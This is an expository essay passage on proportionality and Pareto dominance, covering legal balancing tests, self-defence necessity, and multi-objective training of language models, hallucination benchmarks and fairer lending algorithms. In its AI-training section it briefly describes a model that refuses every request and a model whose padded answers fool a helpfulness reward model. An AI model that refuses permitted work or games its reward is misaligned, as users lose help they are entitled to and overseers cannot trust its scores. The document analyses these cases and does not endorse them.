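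The list of values is harder to make neutral, because leaving a value off amounts to giving it no weight. Sartor answers that judges do not draw up the list alone. Constitutions and statutes specify which values public bodies are to promote, respect or disregard, and the legislature may add goals of its own. A judge still has to interpret this list, but she may not drop a value just because she thinks it unimportant.

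Bilchitz could reply that a test confined to equally effective alternatives protects rights too little to be worth applying. That is a good reason for a court to weigh alternatives at some stage. He would weigh them under necessity and keep a separate final stage for measures with no good alternative, such as the gunshot in Schlink's story of the child in the apple tree.

These two steps closely match Sartor's two standards. Bilchitz's necessity test compares a measure with its alternatives, as the stricter standard does, and his final stage compares it with doing nothing, as the lenient standard does. The two writers therefore disagree more about how freely courts should make these comparisons than about which ones are possible. Sartor's worry about inventive reviewers also applies to Bilchitz's necessity test. Bilchitz partly addresses it by expecting the parties to put the leading alternatives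 before the court and by giving the government's evidence more weight on matters the government knows better.

The placement also affects proposals to abolish the final stage. Jochen von Bernstorff, a German legal scholar, wants courts to keep suitability and necessity but replace case-by-case balancing with fixed rules for groups of cases. Bilchitz answers that some balancing would survive inside necessity. This is true of Bilchitz's moderate version of necessity. But a court that required alternatives to be equally effective could apply von Bernstorff's scheme without trading values off in individual cases, though whoever drafted the fixed rules would still have to weigh values.

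### Necessity in self-defence

Philosophers who write about self-defence also require force to be necessary, which they commonly take to mean that defenders must use the least harmful means that will avert the threat. In a 2012 article on necessity in self-defence and war, Seth Lazar argues that this is too simple, because the available means usually differ in how likely they are to work.

Suppose a woman can stop a murderous attacker by killing him or by shooting him in the leg. Killing him would give her a 96 percent chance of surviving, while shooting him in the leg would give her a 95 percent chance and he would recover. The leg shot is less effective, so a test that strictly requires alternatives to be equally effective would permit the killing.

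On Lazar's account, we should ask whether a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would think that the reduction in risk to the victim justifies the additional harm to the attacker. Harms carry moral weights, so an attacker's injuries may count for less than an innocent victim's. Killing the attacker instead of shooting him in the leg reduces the victim's risk of death by one percentage point. If we ignore his leg wound, this justifies his certain death only if his life counts for no more than a hundredth of hers. If the leg shot gave her only a 66 percent chance of survival, the difference would be thirty points, and she could kill him even if his life counted for three-tenths of hers.

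Under both this test and Sartor's stricter standard, the chosen act fails if a less harmful alternative is better overall. Lazar can adopt such a standard more easily because a defender, unlike a legislature, does not make policy choices that a court has reason to respect. He also judges the act on the evidence available to the defender, much as Sartor would judge a law on what the legislature knew when passing it. The comparison with self-defence supports weighing small differences in effectiveness when courts review legislation, but it does not settle whether judges or legislators should do the weighing.

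### Balancing as economic efficiency

Some lawyers hope that economics can guide balancing as well as the filter. In *Principle of proportionality as principle of economic efficiency*, Portuese (2013) argues that the European Court of Justice already interprets proportionality as a requirement of efficiency. He sets out the argument at length in a chapter of *Law and Economics in Europe*, edited by Mathis (2014). He says that the two tests before balancing fit Pareto-optimality because they remove ineffective measures and needless sacrifices, but that balancing cannot fit it because any choice at that stage leaves someone or something worse off.

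Portuese's chapter therefore describes balancing by another standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency. A change meets this standard if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If cameras are worth 3 million euros to the people who want them, and the objectors would need 2 million to be no worse off, the cameras are efficient even if the objectors receive nothing.

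The best evidence for this reading is a 2002 judgment about an EU ban on an antibiotic made by Pfizer. The company argued that the EU institutions had compared the ban's costs and benefits incorrectly. According to Portuese's chapter, the judges called cost-benefit analysis "a particular expression of the principle of proportionality" in cases involving risk management, and examined the company's arguments on cost-benefit analysis and proportionality together.

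Efficiency would give the balancing stage money as a common unit and the largest net benefit as a definite goal. In its full form, this goal is very demanding. Portuese describes courts as comparing all the legally and factually possible alternatives and selecting the most efficient. If the council's equally weighted scores represented net benefits, only E would pass. G (better lighting alone) meets Sartor's stricter standard because no option with more privacy has a higher total, but even G would fail here.

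Measuring effects in money still requires a value judgment. How much people would pay to avoid being filmed depends partly on their wealth, so a rich district's privacy could count for more than a poor one's. Someone has to decide that a euro counts the same whoever would pay it. Money can also distort the comparison because some effects are easier to price than others. Portuese himself notes that analysts often exaggerate costs and underestimate benefits, many of which are intangible.

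The court's practice is also looser than the theory. *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review*, a November 2025 speech published by Wolters Kluwer, quotes the court's formula that an EU measure fails the final stage if the disadvantages for certain businesses are "wholly disproportionate to the advantages otherwise offered". On the council's scores, face recognition gains 7 points of safety and loses 8 of privacy compared with doing nothing. At equal weights it is inefficient, but few people would call the loss wholly disproportionate.

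Portuese was aware of this gap. *La revisión por el TJ de las injerencias de los poderes públicos* (2011), a Spanish commentary on an earlier working paper of his, quotes his complaint that the court applies a double standard. The court examines the costs of national measures closely, often because it suspects protectionism, but overturns EU measures only for manifest errors. The commentary accepts this deference when the EU limits the powers of member states, but not when it restricts the rights of individuals. If the court had been maximising net benefits, it would have had no reason to distinguish between national and EU rules with the same effects.

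*Principles and methods for increasing efficiency in public law* (2021) adopts the efficiency reading but moves much of the analysis from courts to officials. Officials would compare costs and benefits while drafting a rule, and judges could then check whether the officials had done this properly instead of repeating the comparison. This would help judges who doubt their own ability to weigh values, but would do less for a person whose rights the officials had considered carefully and valued too low.

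### When values cannot be compared

The filter works even if, as some critics of balancing hold, there is no right exchange rate between values such as safety and privacy. The economist Amartya Sen's distinction between best and maximal options helps to explain why. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better than it. If we can rank every pair of options, the best options and the maximal options are the same, but if we cannot, there may be several maximal options and no best one.

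Sen illustrates this with the story of a donkey that starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. Both haystacks are maximal even if the donkey cannot rank them, and eating either is better than starving. The Pareto frontier is the set of maximal options when dominance is the only ranking we accept, so we can identify it without assuming that safety and privacy are comparable.

People who reject exact weights may still accept a range. Sartor cites Sen's observation that agreement on a range is often enough for a shared decision. Suppose the councillors agree only that safety deserves between 0.55 and 0.8 of the weight:

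| Option | Total at 0.55 | Total at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| N: no measure | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| E: better lighting and patrols | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| F: cameras at a few sites | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| C: recordings kept a week | 6.45 | 6.2 |
| D: face recognition | 4.75 | 6.0 |

C beats both D and F at each end of the range. The totals change at a constant rate as the weight changes, so C also beats them everywhere in between. E beats N in the same way. C and E remain, and each beats the other at some of the permitted weights, so both are maximal but neither is best. The filter could not eliminate face recognition, but the councillors have done so without settling on an exact exchange rate.

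Two legal scholars give different accounts of what a judge can do with the options that remain. Virgílio Afonso da Silva argued in 2011 that values without a common unit can still be comparable. In his account, judges compare how much a particular measure would advance one value, such as safety, and set back another, such as privacy, rather than comparing the two in the abstract. It is often clear that a small gain does not justify a large loss. Timothy Endicott, in a 2014 chapter on proportionality and incommensurability, accepts that judges must often decide between considerations that no scale can measure. But he denies that this alone makes their decisions contrary to the rule of law, since someone has to resolve such disputes and a community may have good reason to give judges the task.

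Each view fits a different part of the council's problem. Moving from D to C gives up one point of safety for five of privacy, and da Silva's approach would let a judge call that a small loss for a large gain. Moving from C to E gives up one point of safety for two of privacy, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to do so. Endicott's account seems more accurate for that choice, but it leaves open whether the judge or the council should make it.

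Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, offers a reason to leave such choices to the council. On this view, Alexy's laws of balancing limit a decision-maker's discretion but do not determine which option to prefer. A legislature or court decides legitimately as long as it stays within those limits, so two legislatures could choose differently between C and E without either making a legal mistake. This is closer to Sartor's lenient standard than to a search for the best option.

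Courts can balance without first testing for suitability and necessity. da Silva (2023), in *Balancing may be everywhere, but the proportionality test is not*, complains that many readers see proportionality wherever the word "balancing" appears. A court that goes straight to weighing could ask whether B is better than doing nothing and, giving safety and privacy equal weight, find nothing wrong with it. It would miss the objection that the city could have the same safety with much more privacy.

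Earlier decisions can narrow the choice further, even if nobody can state the weights behind them. Sartor imagines that a court has already rejected a law for storing the DNA of everyone accused of a crime for ten years, because the harm to privacy outweighed the benefit to security. The legislature now wants to store every citizen's DNA for twenty years. Suppose everyone agrees that this would double the harm and increase the benefit by only a fifth. Whatever weights the court used, the harm must outweigh the benefit by even more under the new law. To defend it, the government would have to dispute the estimates or persuade the court that its earlier decision was wrong.

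## 2017 to 2026: training AI systems on several values at once

A developer who trains a language model has the city council's problem on a much larger scale, because every answer the model might give is an option. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the attic. One answer explains which insecticide to use and how to stay safe, and another tells the user to call a pest controller. The first is more helpful and the second is less risky, so people can disagree about which is better. A third answer explains the insecticide badly and omits the safety warning, so it is less helpful and riskier than the first. Training should discourage the third answer no matter how people weigh helpfulness against risk.

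Developers usually call the two values *helpfulness* and *harmlessness*. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers to predict which one people would prefer. If people say only which answer is better overall, the data already reflects how they weigh the two values. Developers can instead ask them to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, train a reward model for each, and choose the weights later.

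### A weighted sum of rewards

The simplest method adds the two scores together, with weights that the developer chooses before training. With invented scores, the three answers about wasps might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at equal weights | Total with 0.7 on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Call a pest controller | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
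| Poor instructions, no warning | 7 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

During training, the model produces answers, the reward models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high totals become more likely. With equal weights, the model learns to explain. With a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness, it learns to refer people to a pest controller. No positive weights favour the third answer, as the weighted-sum theorem implies.

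However, the theorem is about the option with the highest total, which training only approaches. If two runs use the same weights and one goes badly, the model from the better run can dominate the model from the other.

A developer who wants to see other tradeoffs has to train again with different weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two values, 66 for three, and 1,001 for five. Few developers would pay for 1,001 training runs so that someone could see the frontier before choosing.

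### Choosing the tradeoff after training

Later methods produced a family of models with less training. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues trained one copy of a model for each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. With one copy trained for helpfulness and another for caution, changing each copy's share of the average gives a range of models, from more helpful to more cautious, after only two training runs. Other developers train a single model that takes the weight on each reward as part of its input, so a user can change the tradeoff from one request to the next.

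The values still have to be weighted, but only after the developer has measured what each setting achieves. A hospital and a game studio could then pick different settings of the same model. The developer can remove dominated settings before offering the rest. Suppose the middle setting scores 7 on helpfulness and 8 on harmlessness, while the next one towards helpfulness scores 6.8 and 6. The second is worse on both, so nobody has a reason to pick it, although it would look like a reasonable compromise to a user who saw only the slider's position.

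Such gaps can occur because averaging the copies' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour. The method works best when the copies started from the same model and their parameters are still close.

Choosing between finished models at random is more predictable. If one model scores 9 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness, and another scores 5 and 9, a service that picks one of them by coin toss has expected scores of 7 and 6.5. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) assumes that a machine can randomize in this way once, before it acts. That makes the problem convex, so for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights that select it. This solution may not suit a user who needs a moderately cautious answer, because the user always gets either the less cautious model or the more cautious one.

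### Steps that improve every objective

Jean-Antoine Désidéri set out multiple-gradient descent in 2012. At each step of training, the method looks for a small change to the model that improves every score at once, without anyone having to choose weights.

The method uses *gradients*. The gradient of a score lists, for each parameter, how fast the score rises as that parameter increases. To find how a small change in the parameters affects the score, one multiplies each parameter's change by its number in the gradient and adds the results.

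In a hypothetical model with only two parameters, helpfulness has the gradient (5, 0) and harmlessness has the gradient (−2, 1). Raising the first parameter makes the model more helpful but less harmless. Raising the second makes it more harmless without making it less helpful.

A weighted sum with equal weights moves along the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.5). Helpfulness rises at a rate of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, and harmlessness changes at a rate of −2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −2.5. This step sacrifices some harmlessness even though another step would improve both scores.

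Multiple-gradient descent considers every blend of the two gradients and takes the shortest one, which mathematicians call the minimum-norm vector. With a share α for helpfulness, the blend is

α(5, 0) + (1 − α)(−2, 1) = (7α − 2, 1 − α).

Its squared length is (7α − 2)² + (1 − α)² = 50α² − 30α + 5, which is smallest at α = 0.3. The blend is then (0.1, 0.7), and the two directions compare as follows:

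| Direction of the step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: (1.5, 0.5) | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Minimum norm: (0.1, 0.7) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The two rates of gain are equal for a geometric reason. If we draw the gradients as arrows from one point, the tips of all the blends lie on the line between the two arrowheads. The shortest blend reaches the nearest point on that line and meets the line at a right angle, so both gradients extend equally far in its direction. If the nearest point is instead an end of the line, the shortest blend is the shorter gradient, and the other score rises at least as fast.

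The share of 0.3 follows from the two gradients and changes as they change, so it doesn't reflect a judgment about what helpfulness is worth. If the steps are small enough, each one produces a model that dominates the one before it. Training stops when the shortest blend has length zero, as it does with gradients of (5, 0) and (−2, 0), where any change that helps one score hurts the other. Unlike the necessity test, the method searches for improvements in both scores.

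A developer who uses the method still influences the tradeoff through the choice of starting model. Two developers who follow the same rule can finish at different points on the frontier if one starts from a bold model and the other from a timid one. For example, if a model refuses every request and no change could make it more harmless, its harmlessness gradient is zero, so the shortest blend of the gradients has length zero and training stops immediately. The model is useless but may well be undominated, and improving on it requires giving up a little harmlessness for a lot of help.

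The method's result also depends on the units of the scores. If the developer multiplies all harmlessness scores by ten, the method equalizes the gains on the new scale. Helpfulness then rises ten times as fast as harmlessness on the old scale. Both scores still improve, but training takes a different path and may end at a different tradeoff. This rescaling does not change which options the filter removes.

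*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm efficient enough for models with billions of parameters and proves that it converges to *Pareto stationary* points, where no small change improves every score. A model at such a point may still be dominated, because a larger change might make it both more helpful and more harmless. Similarly, a climber on the lower of two peaks cannot gain height with any small step, even though the other peak is higher.

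### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO, 2025) tests a version of multiple-gradient descent on language models, using two preference datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF contains 83,400 entries with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains nearly 170,000 human preferences about the same two values. The trained models answer 8,550 prompts from the HH-RLHF test set.

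The comparison below covers several ways of using the two scores, all but one of which are baselines. PPO is a standard algorithm for training a model on rewards.

| Method | What it does with the two scores |
|---|---|
| PPO-H | Trains on helpfulness alone |
| PPO-S | Trains on harmlessness alone |
| Adaptive weights | Starts with one half each and changes the weights during training |
| MGDA | Takes the minimum-norm step with the gradients as they are |
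| GAPO | Rescales the gradients before combining them |

The plain MGDA baseline is the most informative because it isolates the effect of rescaling. Without rescaling, the score with the shorter gradient most influences the step's direction. In the example with two parameters, the blend gave harmlessness a share of 0.7 mainly because its gradient was shorter. Dividing each gradient by its length would make the direction independent of the units.

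GAPO ran with two settings of *p*, a number that controls its adjustment. According to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, the version with *p* = 1 scored high on both values and had the best balance of all the methods. This result is useful but weaker than dominance. If a model trained on helpfulness alone is even slightly more helpful, GAPO does not dominate it, and calling GAPO's balance the best requires a judgment about how to weigh the two values. A developer of a tool for chemists might give helpfulness more weight and prefer the other model.

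The scores that guide this training come from reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to predict human judgment. No person reads every answer during training, and the predictions can be wrong, so a model can appear to improve when it hasn't. If the reward model for helpfulness overrates long answers, for example, padding raises the helpfulness score and leaves the harmlessness score unchanged. A long-winded model then appears to dominate a concise one. Drawing the frontier with the same reward models won't reveal the mistake, but people could discover it by comparing the two models' answers directly.

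Developers of commercial models also report the two sides separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 model, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but gave harmless answers in single exchanges slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. In computer security tests run without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 assisted with legitimate and dual-use tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious ones least often. On these results, the filter would keep Opus 5.5 because it ranks first on one value, even though it ranks last on the other. A developer who thinks the model refuses too few malicious requests would need to set a minimum refusal rate or weigh the two values against each other.

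### When the parties disagree about the facts

All these methods assume that everyone accepts the scores and can disagree only about how much each value counts. Critch's 2017 paper deals with two parties who share an AI system and also hold different beliefs about the world. The parties might be two countries that would otherwise build rival systems, or a couple with one household robot.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green.

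If the robot splits the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead instruct the robot to give Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. By their own estimates, both do better than with an equal split.

A robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one-third, splits the cake if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds. Critch proves that every fixed weight, including those where the robot is indifferent, leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

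The general theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal policy must do instead. The robot evaluates Alice's interests using Alice's beliefs and Bob's interests using Bob's. At each point, it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability which that party had given to everything the robot has observed so far:

current weight = starting weight × probability the party gave to the observations.

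If Alice and Bob start with weights of one half each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so they can be scaled to 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it is worth 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 produces the same plan.

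Small differences in prediction add up over time. If Alice gives each of three successive observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.4, her weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.77. If something happens that one party considered impossible, that party's weight drops to zero and stays there.

Alice and Bob can still set their starting weights once, when they agree on the robot, but fixing those weights permanently would mean giving up a plan that both prefer. When two parties hold the same beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and fixed weights are enough. The theorem therefore gives a company that trains a model on its own view of the facts no reason to let the weight on harmlessness change over time.

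The bet on the cake may not be a real improvement, since it benefits both parties only because they disagree. If an observer gives red a probability of *p*, the observer expects Alice to get 30*p* and Bob to get 30(1 − *p*). Both would beat the equal split only if *p* were above two-thirds and below one-third, which is impossible. So an observer with any consistent belief expects at least one of them to do worse, and expects the total to fall from 40 to 30. Whether the equal split is dominated therefore depends on whose beliefs are used to score the options. Respect for the parties' own choices favors using their beliefs, but the case for settling the factual dispute first is stronger when a shared system makes decisions that could ruin one side.

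Critch also points out that Pareto-optimality is not enough for a fair agreement, since a policy that serves only Alice satisfies it. Each party will compare the deal with what it could get alone, and may exaggerate that alternative to win a higher starting weight. The theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. If Alice and Bob disagree only because she has evidence he lacks, the two could gain by sharing it before they bet on their disagreement.

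### Accuracy and guessing in autumn 2026

Current models also differ in how they handle questions they cannot answer. A model that always answers will sometimes be right by luck, but it will also mislead people. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures both effects with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test made up of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it does not know.

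The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of the three figures determine the third. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a hallucination rate of 50 percent and a net score of 48. If its accuracy is *a* percent, then *a* − 0.5(100 − *a*) = 48, so *a* is about 65. With the figures from the test's results page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), four models can be compared:

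| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% (calculated) | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% (calculated) | 22% | 46 |

Each step down the table increases both accuracy and guessing, so none of the four dominates another. Together they form a Pareto frontier. Between Carbon and Opus 5.5, accuracy rises by 7 points and guessing by 39.

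A fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, appears to be dominated by Opus 5.5. Both have a hallucination rate of 50 percent, but Astra's net score is not among the three highest, the lowest of which is 46. Its accuracy can therefore be at most about 64 percent, slightly below that of Opus 5.5. Rounding could hide a small advantage for Astra in hallucination rate. Cost is a stronger reason to keep Astra on the list for a buyer who counts money as a third value. On the firm's wider set of tests, Astra costs $6.25 per task and Opus 5.5 costs $10.04.

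The frontier moved again in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59 percent of the questions it cannot answer correctly and that only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate. If the accuracy ranking includes Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra dominates that older model because it is at least as accurate and guesses less.

Such comparisons require every model to answer the same questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15 percent for Argon on an earlier version of the test. After the firm revised the questions, the rate was 4 percent. A table that mixed the two versions could make a model look dominated only because it had answered different questions.

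The definition of the hallucination rate can also hide an improvement. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20 percent. If the model then learns the answers to 30 of the 40, its accuracy rises to 80 percent. It is more useful and no more misleading, but its hallucination rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. The new version therefore doesn't dominate the old one on accuracy and hallucination rate, though it does on accuracy and the share of all questions answered wrongly. None of the four models in the table is dominated on that second pair of measures either.

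To choose among them, a buyer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. On the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Carbon comes first. Argon comes first if a wrong answer cancels more than about four right ones, and Fable 5.1 does if it cancels less than about 0.57 of a right one. There is almost no range in which Opus 5.5 comes first. It is practically level with Carbon and Fable 5.1 near 0.57, and at least one of them beats it everywhere else. This is nearly the same problem as with the council's cameras at a few sites.

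Artificial Analysis (2026) itself weighs accuracy against hallucination in more than one way. In the overall index it introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. With those weights, Argon gets 9.6 index points from the test and Opus 5.5 gets about 9.0, although Opus 5.5 has the higher net score. Carbon is ahead of both on either measure. If a hospital thought one wrong answer cancelled ten right ones, Argon would score 27 points, Carbon would score 12, and both Claude models would fall far below zero.

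## 2019 to 2026: checking AI designs against less harmful alternatives

A court that applies the necessity test takes one measure and asks whether a better alternative was available, without mapping the whole frontier. People now ask the same question about AI systems. A rejected borrower may want to know whether the bank could have used a fairer scoring model, and a student may wonder whether a chatbot that refused her chemistry question could have answered part of it.

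### Equally accurate models, unequal approval rates

US discrimination law has a test much like the necessity test. Under *disparate impact*, people can challenge a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another, even if nobody intended this. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate the steps with the example of a loan. A rejected applicant shows that the lender approves men more often than women. The lender replies that its model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that would meet that need equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

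If accuracy and the gap are the only values at stake, such an alternative dominates the lender's model, so the judge doesn't have to decide how many bad loans a smaller gap is worth.

These alternatives can exist because equally accurate models often make different mistakes. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and 350 of each would repay. Model X's only errors are rejecting 20 of the reliable men and 80 of the reliable women. Model Y's only errors are rejecting 50 of each. Both models classify 90 percent of applicants correctly, but X approves 66 percent of men and 54 percent of women, while Y approves 60 percent of each.

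The model a lender ends up with can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random number that starts the training. A lender could therefore train many versions and keep the one with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. For each kind of model, they trained 10,000 versions by changing the random number or resampling the training records. They then sampled up to 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on records not used in training or selection.

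The results below are for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They compare the chosen version with the average of the versions drawn. Utility rises with the share of qualified people a model selects and falls with the share of unqualified people it selects.

| Kind of model | What varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
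| Decision tree | Training records | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training records | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Random number | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| Random forest | Training records | −1.0 | +0.012 |

With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the search improved both values. With logistic regression, it reduced the gap but also lowered utility somewhat, so a lender would have to weigh one against the other. The second dataset, German Credit, is much smaller and had hardly any gap initially, and the search did not reliably reduce it.

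The average version is also an easy standard to beat. A lender that had already chosen the most useful of its 100 random forests would probably lose some utility by switching to the one with the smallest gap.

In about 63 percent of the searches that resampled records for random forests, at least one rejected model had a smaller gap on new records than the chosen one. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for having considered and rejected a fairer model, since firms that search in good faith will often do so.

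### Better on the records, worse on the next applicant

A court needs scores for both models to compare them, but scores based on past records can be misleading. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves everyone in a lender's old records who repaid, rejects everyone in them who did not, and approves every applicant since. If no two applicants are identical, the rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones. It would dominate almost any real model on those scores, but no lender could use it because it approves every new applicant.

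A less extreme version of the problem arises when a plaintiff offers a very complex model that has in effect memorised the records. Developers normally detect this by testing the model on data they have held back, but if the plaintiff has seen all the records, the court has no such data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how each model would perform in future. Under their definition, an alternative counts if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap.

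The court must also choose which records to use for the projection. Suppose two models looked the same during development, the lender picked one arbitrarily, and a year of applications then showed that the other had a smaller gap. The lender could not have known this, so the new records are a poor basis for blaming it, but they are the best guide to which model it should use from now on. Sartor would judge a legislature on the evidence it had when it acted, and that standard suits a claim for damages better than an order to change the model.

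### Two proved limits and what they leave open

A lender might argue that it can't shrink the gap without losing accuracy. Suppose that 400 of the 500 men would repay but only 300 of the 500 women. A perfectly accurate model would approve 80 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Laufer and colleagues calculated how accurate a model must be before this argument works. They define utility as the share of good applicants approved, minus λ times the share of bad applicants approved, where λ reflects how costly bad loans are. Some rule without any gap matches a model's utility if and only if that utility is no higher than

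1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (difference in repayment rates).

Here *n*₁ is the size of the group with the higher repayment rate, *n*₂ is the size of the other, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants. With λ = 1, the threshold in the example is 1 − (500/700) × 0.2, or about 0.86. A direct count gives the same result. Closing the gap with the least loss of utility means turning away 100 men who would have repaid, which leaves 600 of the 700 good applicants approved and no bad ones. Above the threshold some gap is unavoidable, but it may be smaller than 20 points. At a utility of 0.93, for example, the smallest possible gap is about 10 points.

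Real models seldom come close to such thresholds, so a lender can rarely claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem covers every possible way of sorting the applicants, including rules that a lender could apply only if it already knew who would repay. The necessity test requires an alternative that the lender could have used, which the theorem does not identify.

A second theorem shows that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is *NP-complete*, even for a lender with complete information about its applicants. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. However, Laufer and colleagues also show that such a lender can quickly get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap. The difficulty therefore disappears if the law ignores tiny improvements, as the Canadian court did when it asked for a "significantly less intrusive" measure.

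*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the alternative more strictly. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these counts. This rules out closing the gap by turning away 100 reliable men, if doing so makes the model less accurate for men. But the definition also admits a model that is more accurate for both groups and exactly as unequal as before. That model dominates the original but is no less discriminatory. It doesn't address the complaint of someone who was discriminated against, just as adding patrols gave no privacy to the resident who complained about street lighting.

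The same paper turns the definition into a statistical test whose starting assumption is that no alternative exists. With few records, the test will seldom reject that assumption, so the existing model passes for lack of evidence.

### American law in 2026

The federal government has spent 2026 narrowing the doctrine. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on employment, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). According to the opinion, an employer has to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A worker must then prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and be equally effective, counting "the cost or other burdens". The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

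On this reading, the employer's burden is close to suitability and the worker's is close to strict necessity, with no balancing afterwards. Federal guidelines from 1978 had also required balancing, which the opinion rejects. It quotes the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who describes the guidelines as requiring that a hiring test predict job performance well enough to justify its disparate impact.

The strict wording is open to dispute. When the opinion quotes the statute, it adds the words "equally effective" in brackets, taking them from a 1989 judgment. It also quotes a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court described an alternative that "serves the entity's legitimate needs", which could include one that works slightly less well.

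The opinion also uses dominance in an unusual way, by treating disparate impact as a means of detecting hidden intent. If an employer refuses a fairer alternative that costs nothing and works as well, it may have wanted the unequal result. If the alternative is worse in some way, the employer probably had an innocent reason to refuse it. This inference makes sense when someone has offered the employer the alternative. It is much weaker for algorithms, because a firm that has trained one of thousands of possible models may never have known that a fairer one existed. Not looking for one may deserve criticism even if it doesn't reveal a bad motive.

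Under the opinion, even a race-neutral decision is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a firm that trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap might be discriminating. Anyone who counts indifference to race as a separate value will also say that the fairer model is worse on that value and so does not Pareto-dominate the others. The reply is that the firm has to pick one of the 100 anyway, and no applicant has a claim to the model that a particular random number produced. The models in the experiments did not explicitly use group membership when they scored people, although the researchers used it to choose among them.

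The opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which asked for it, and changes no statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. The government has gone further in lending. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, compares the old and new federal credit rules. The old official commentary allowed a practice with unequal effects only if it met a business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that the credit statute contains no such test. A lender that uses a dominated model without intending to discriminate no longer breaks this rule.

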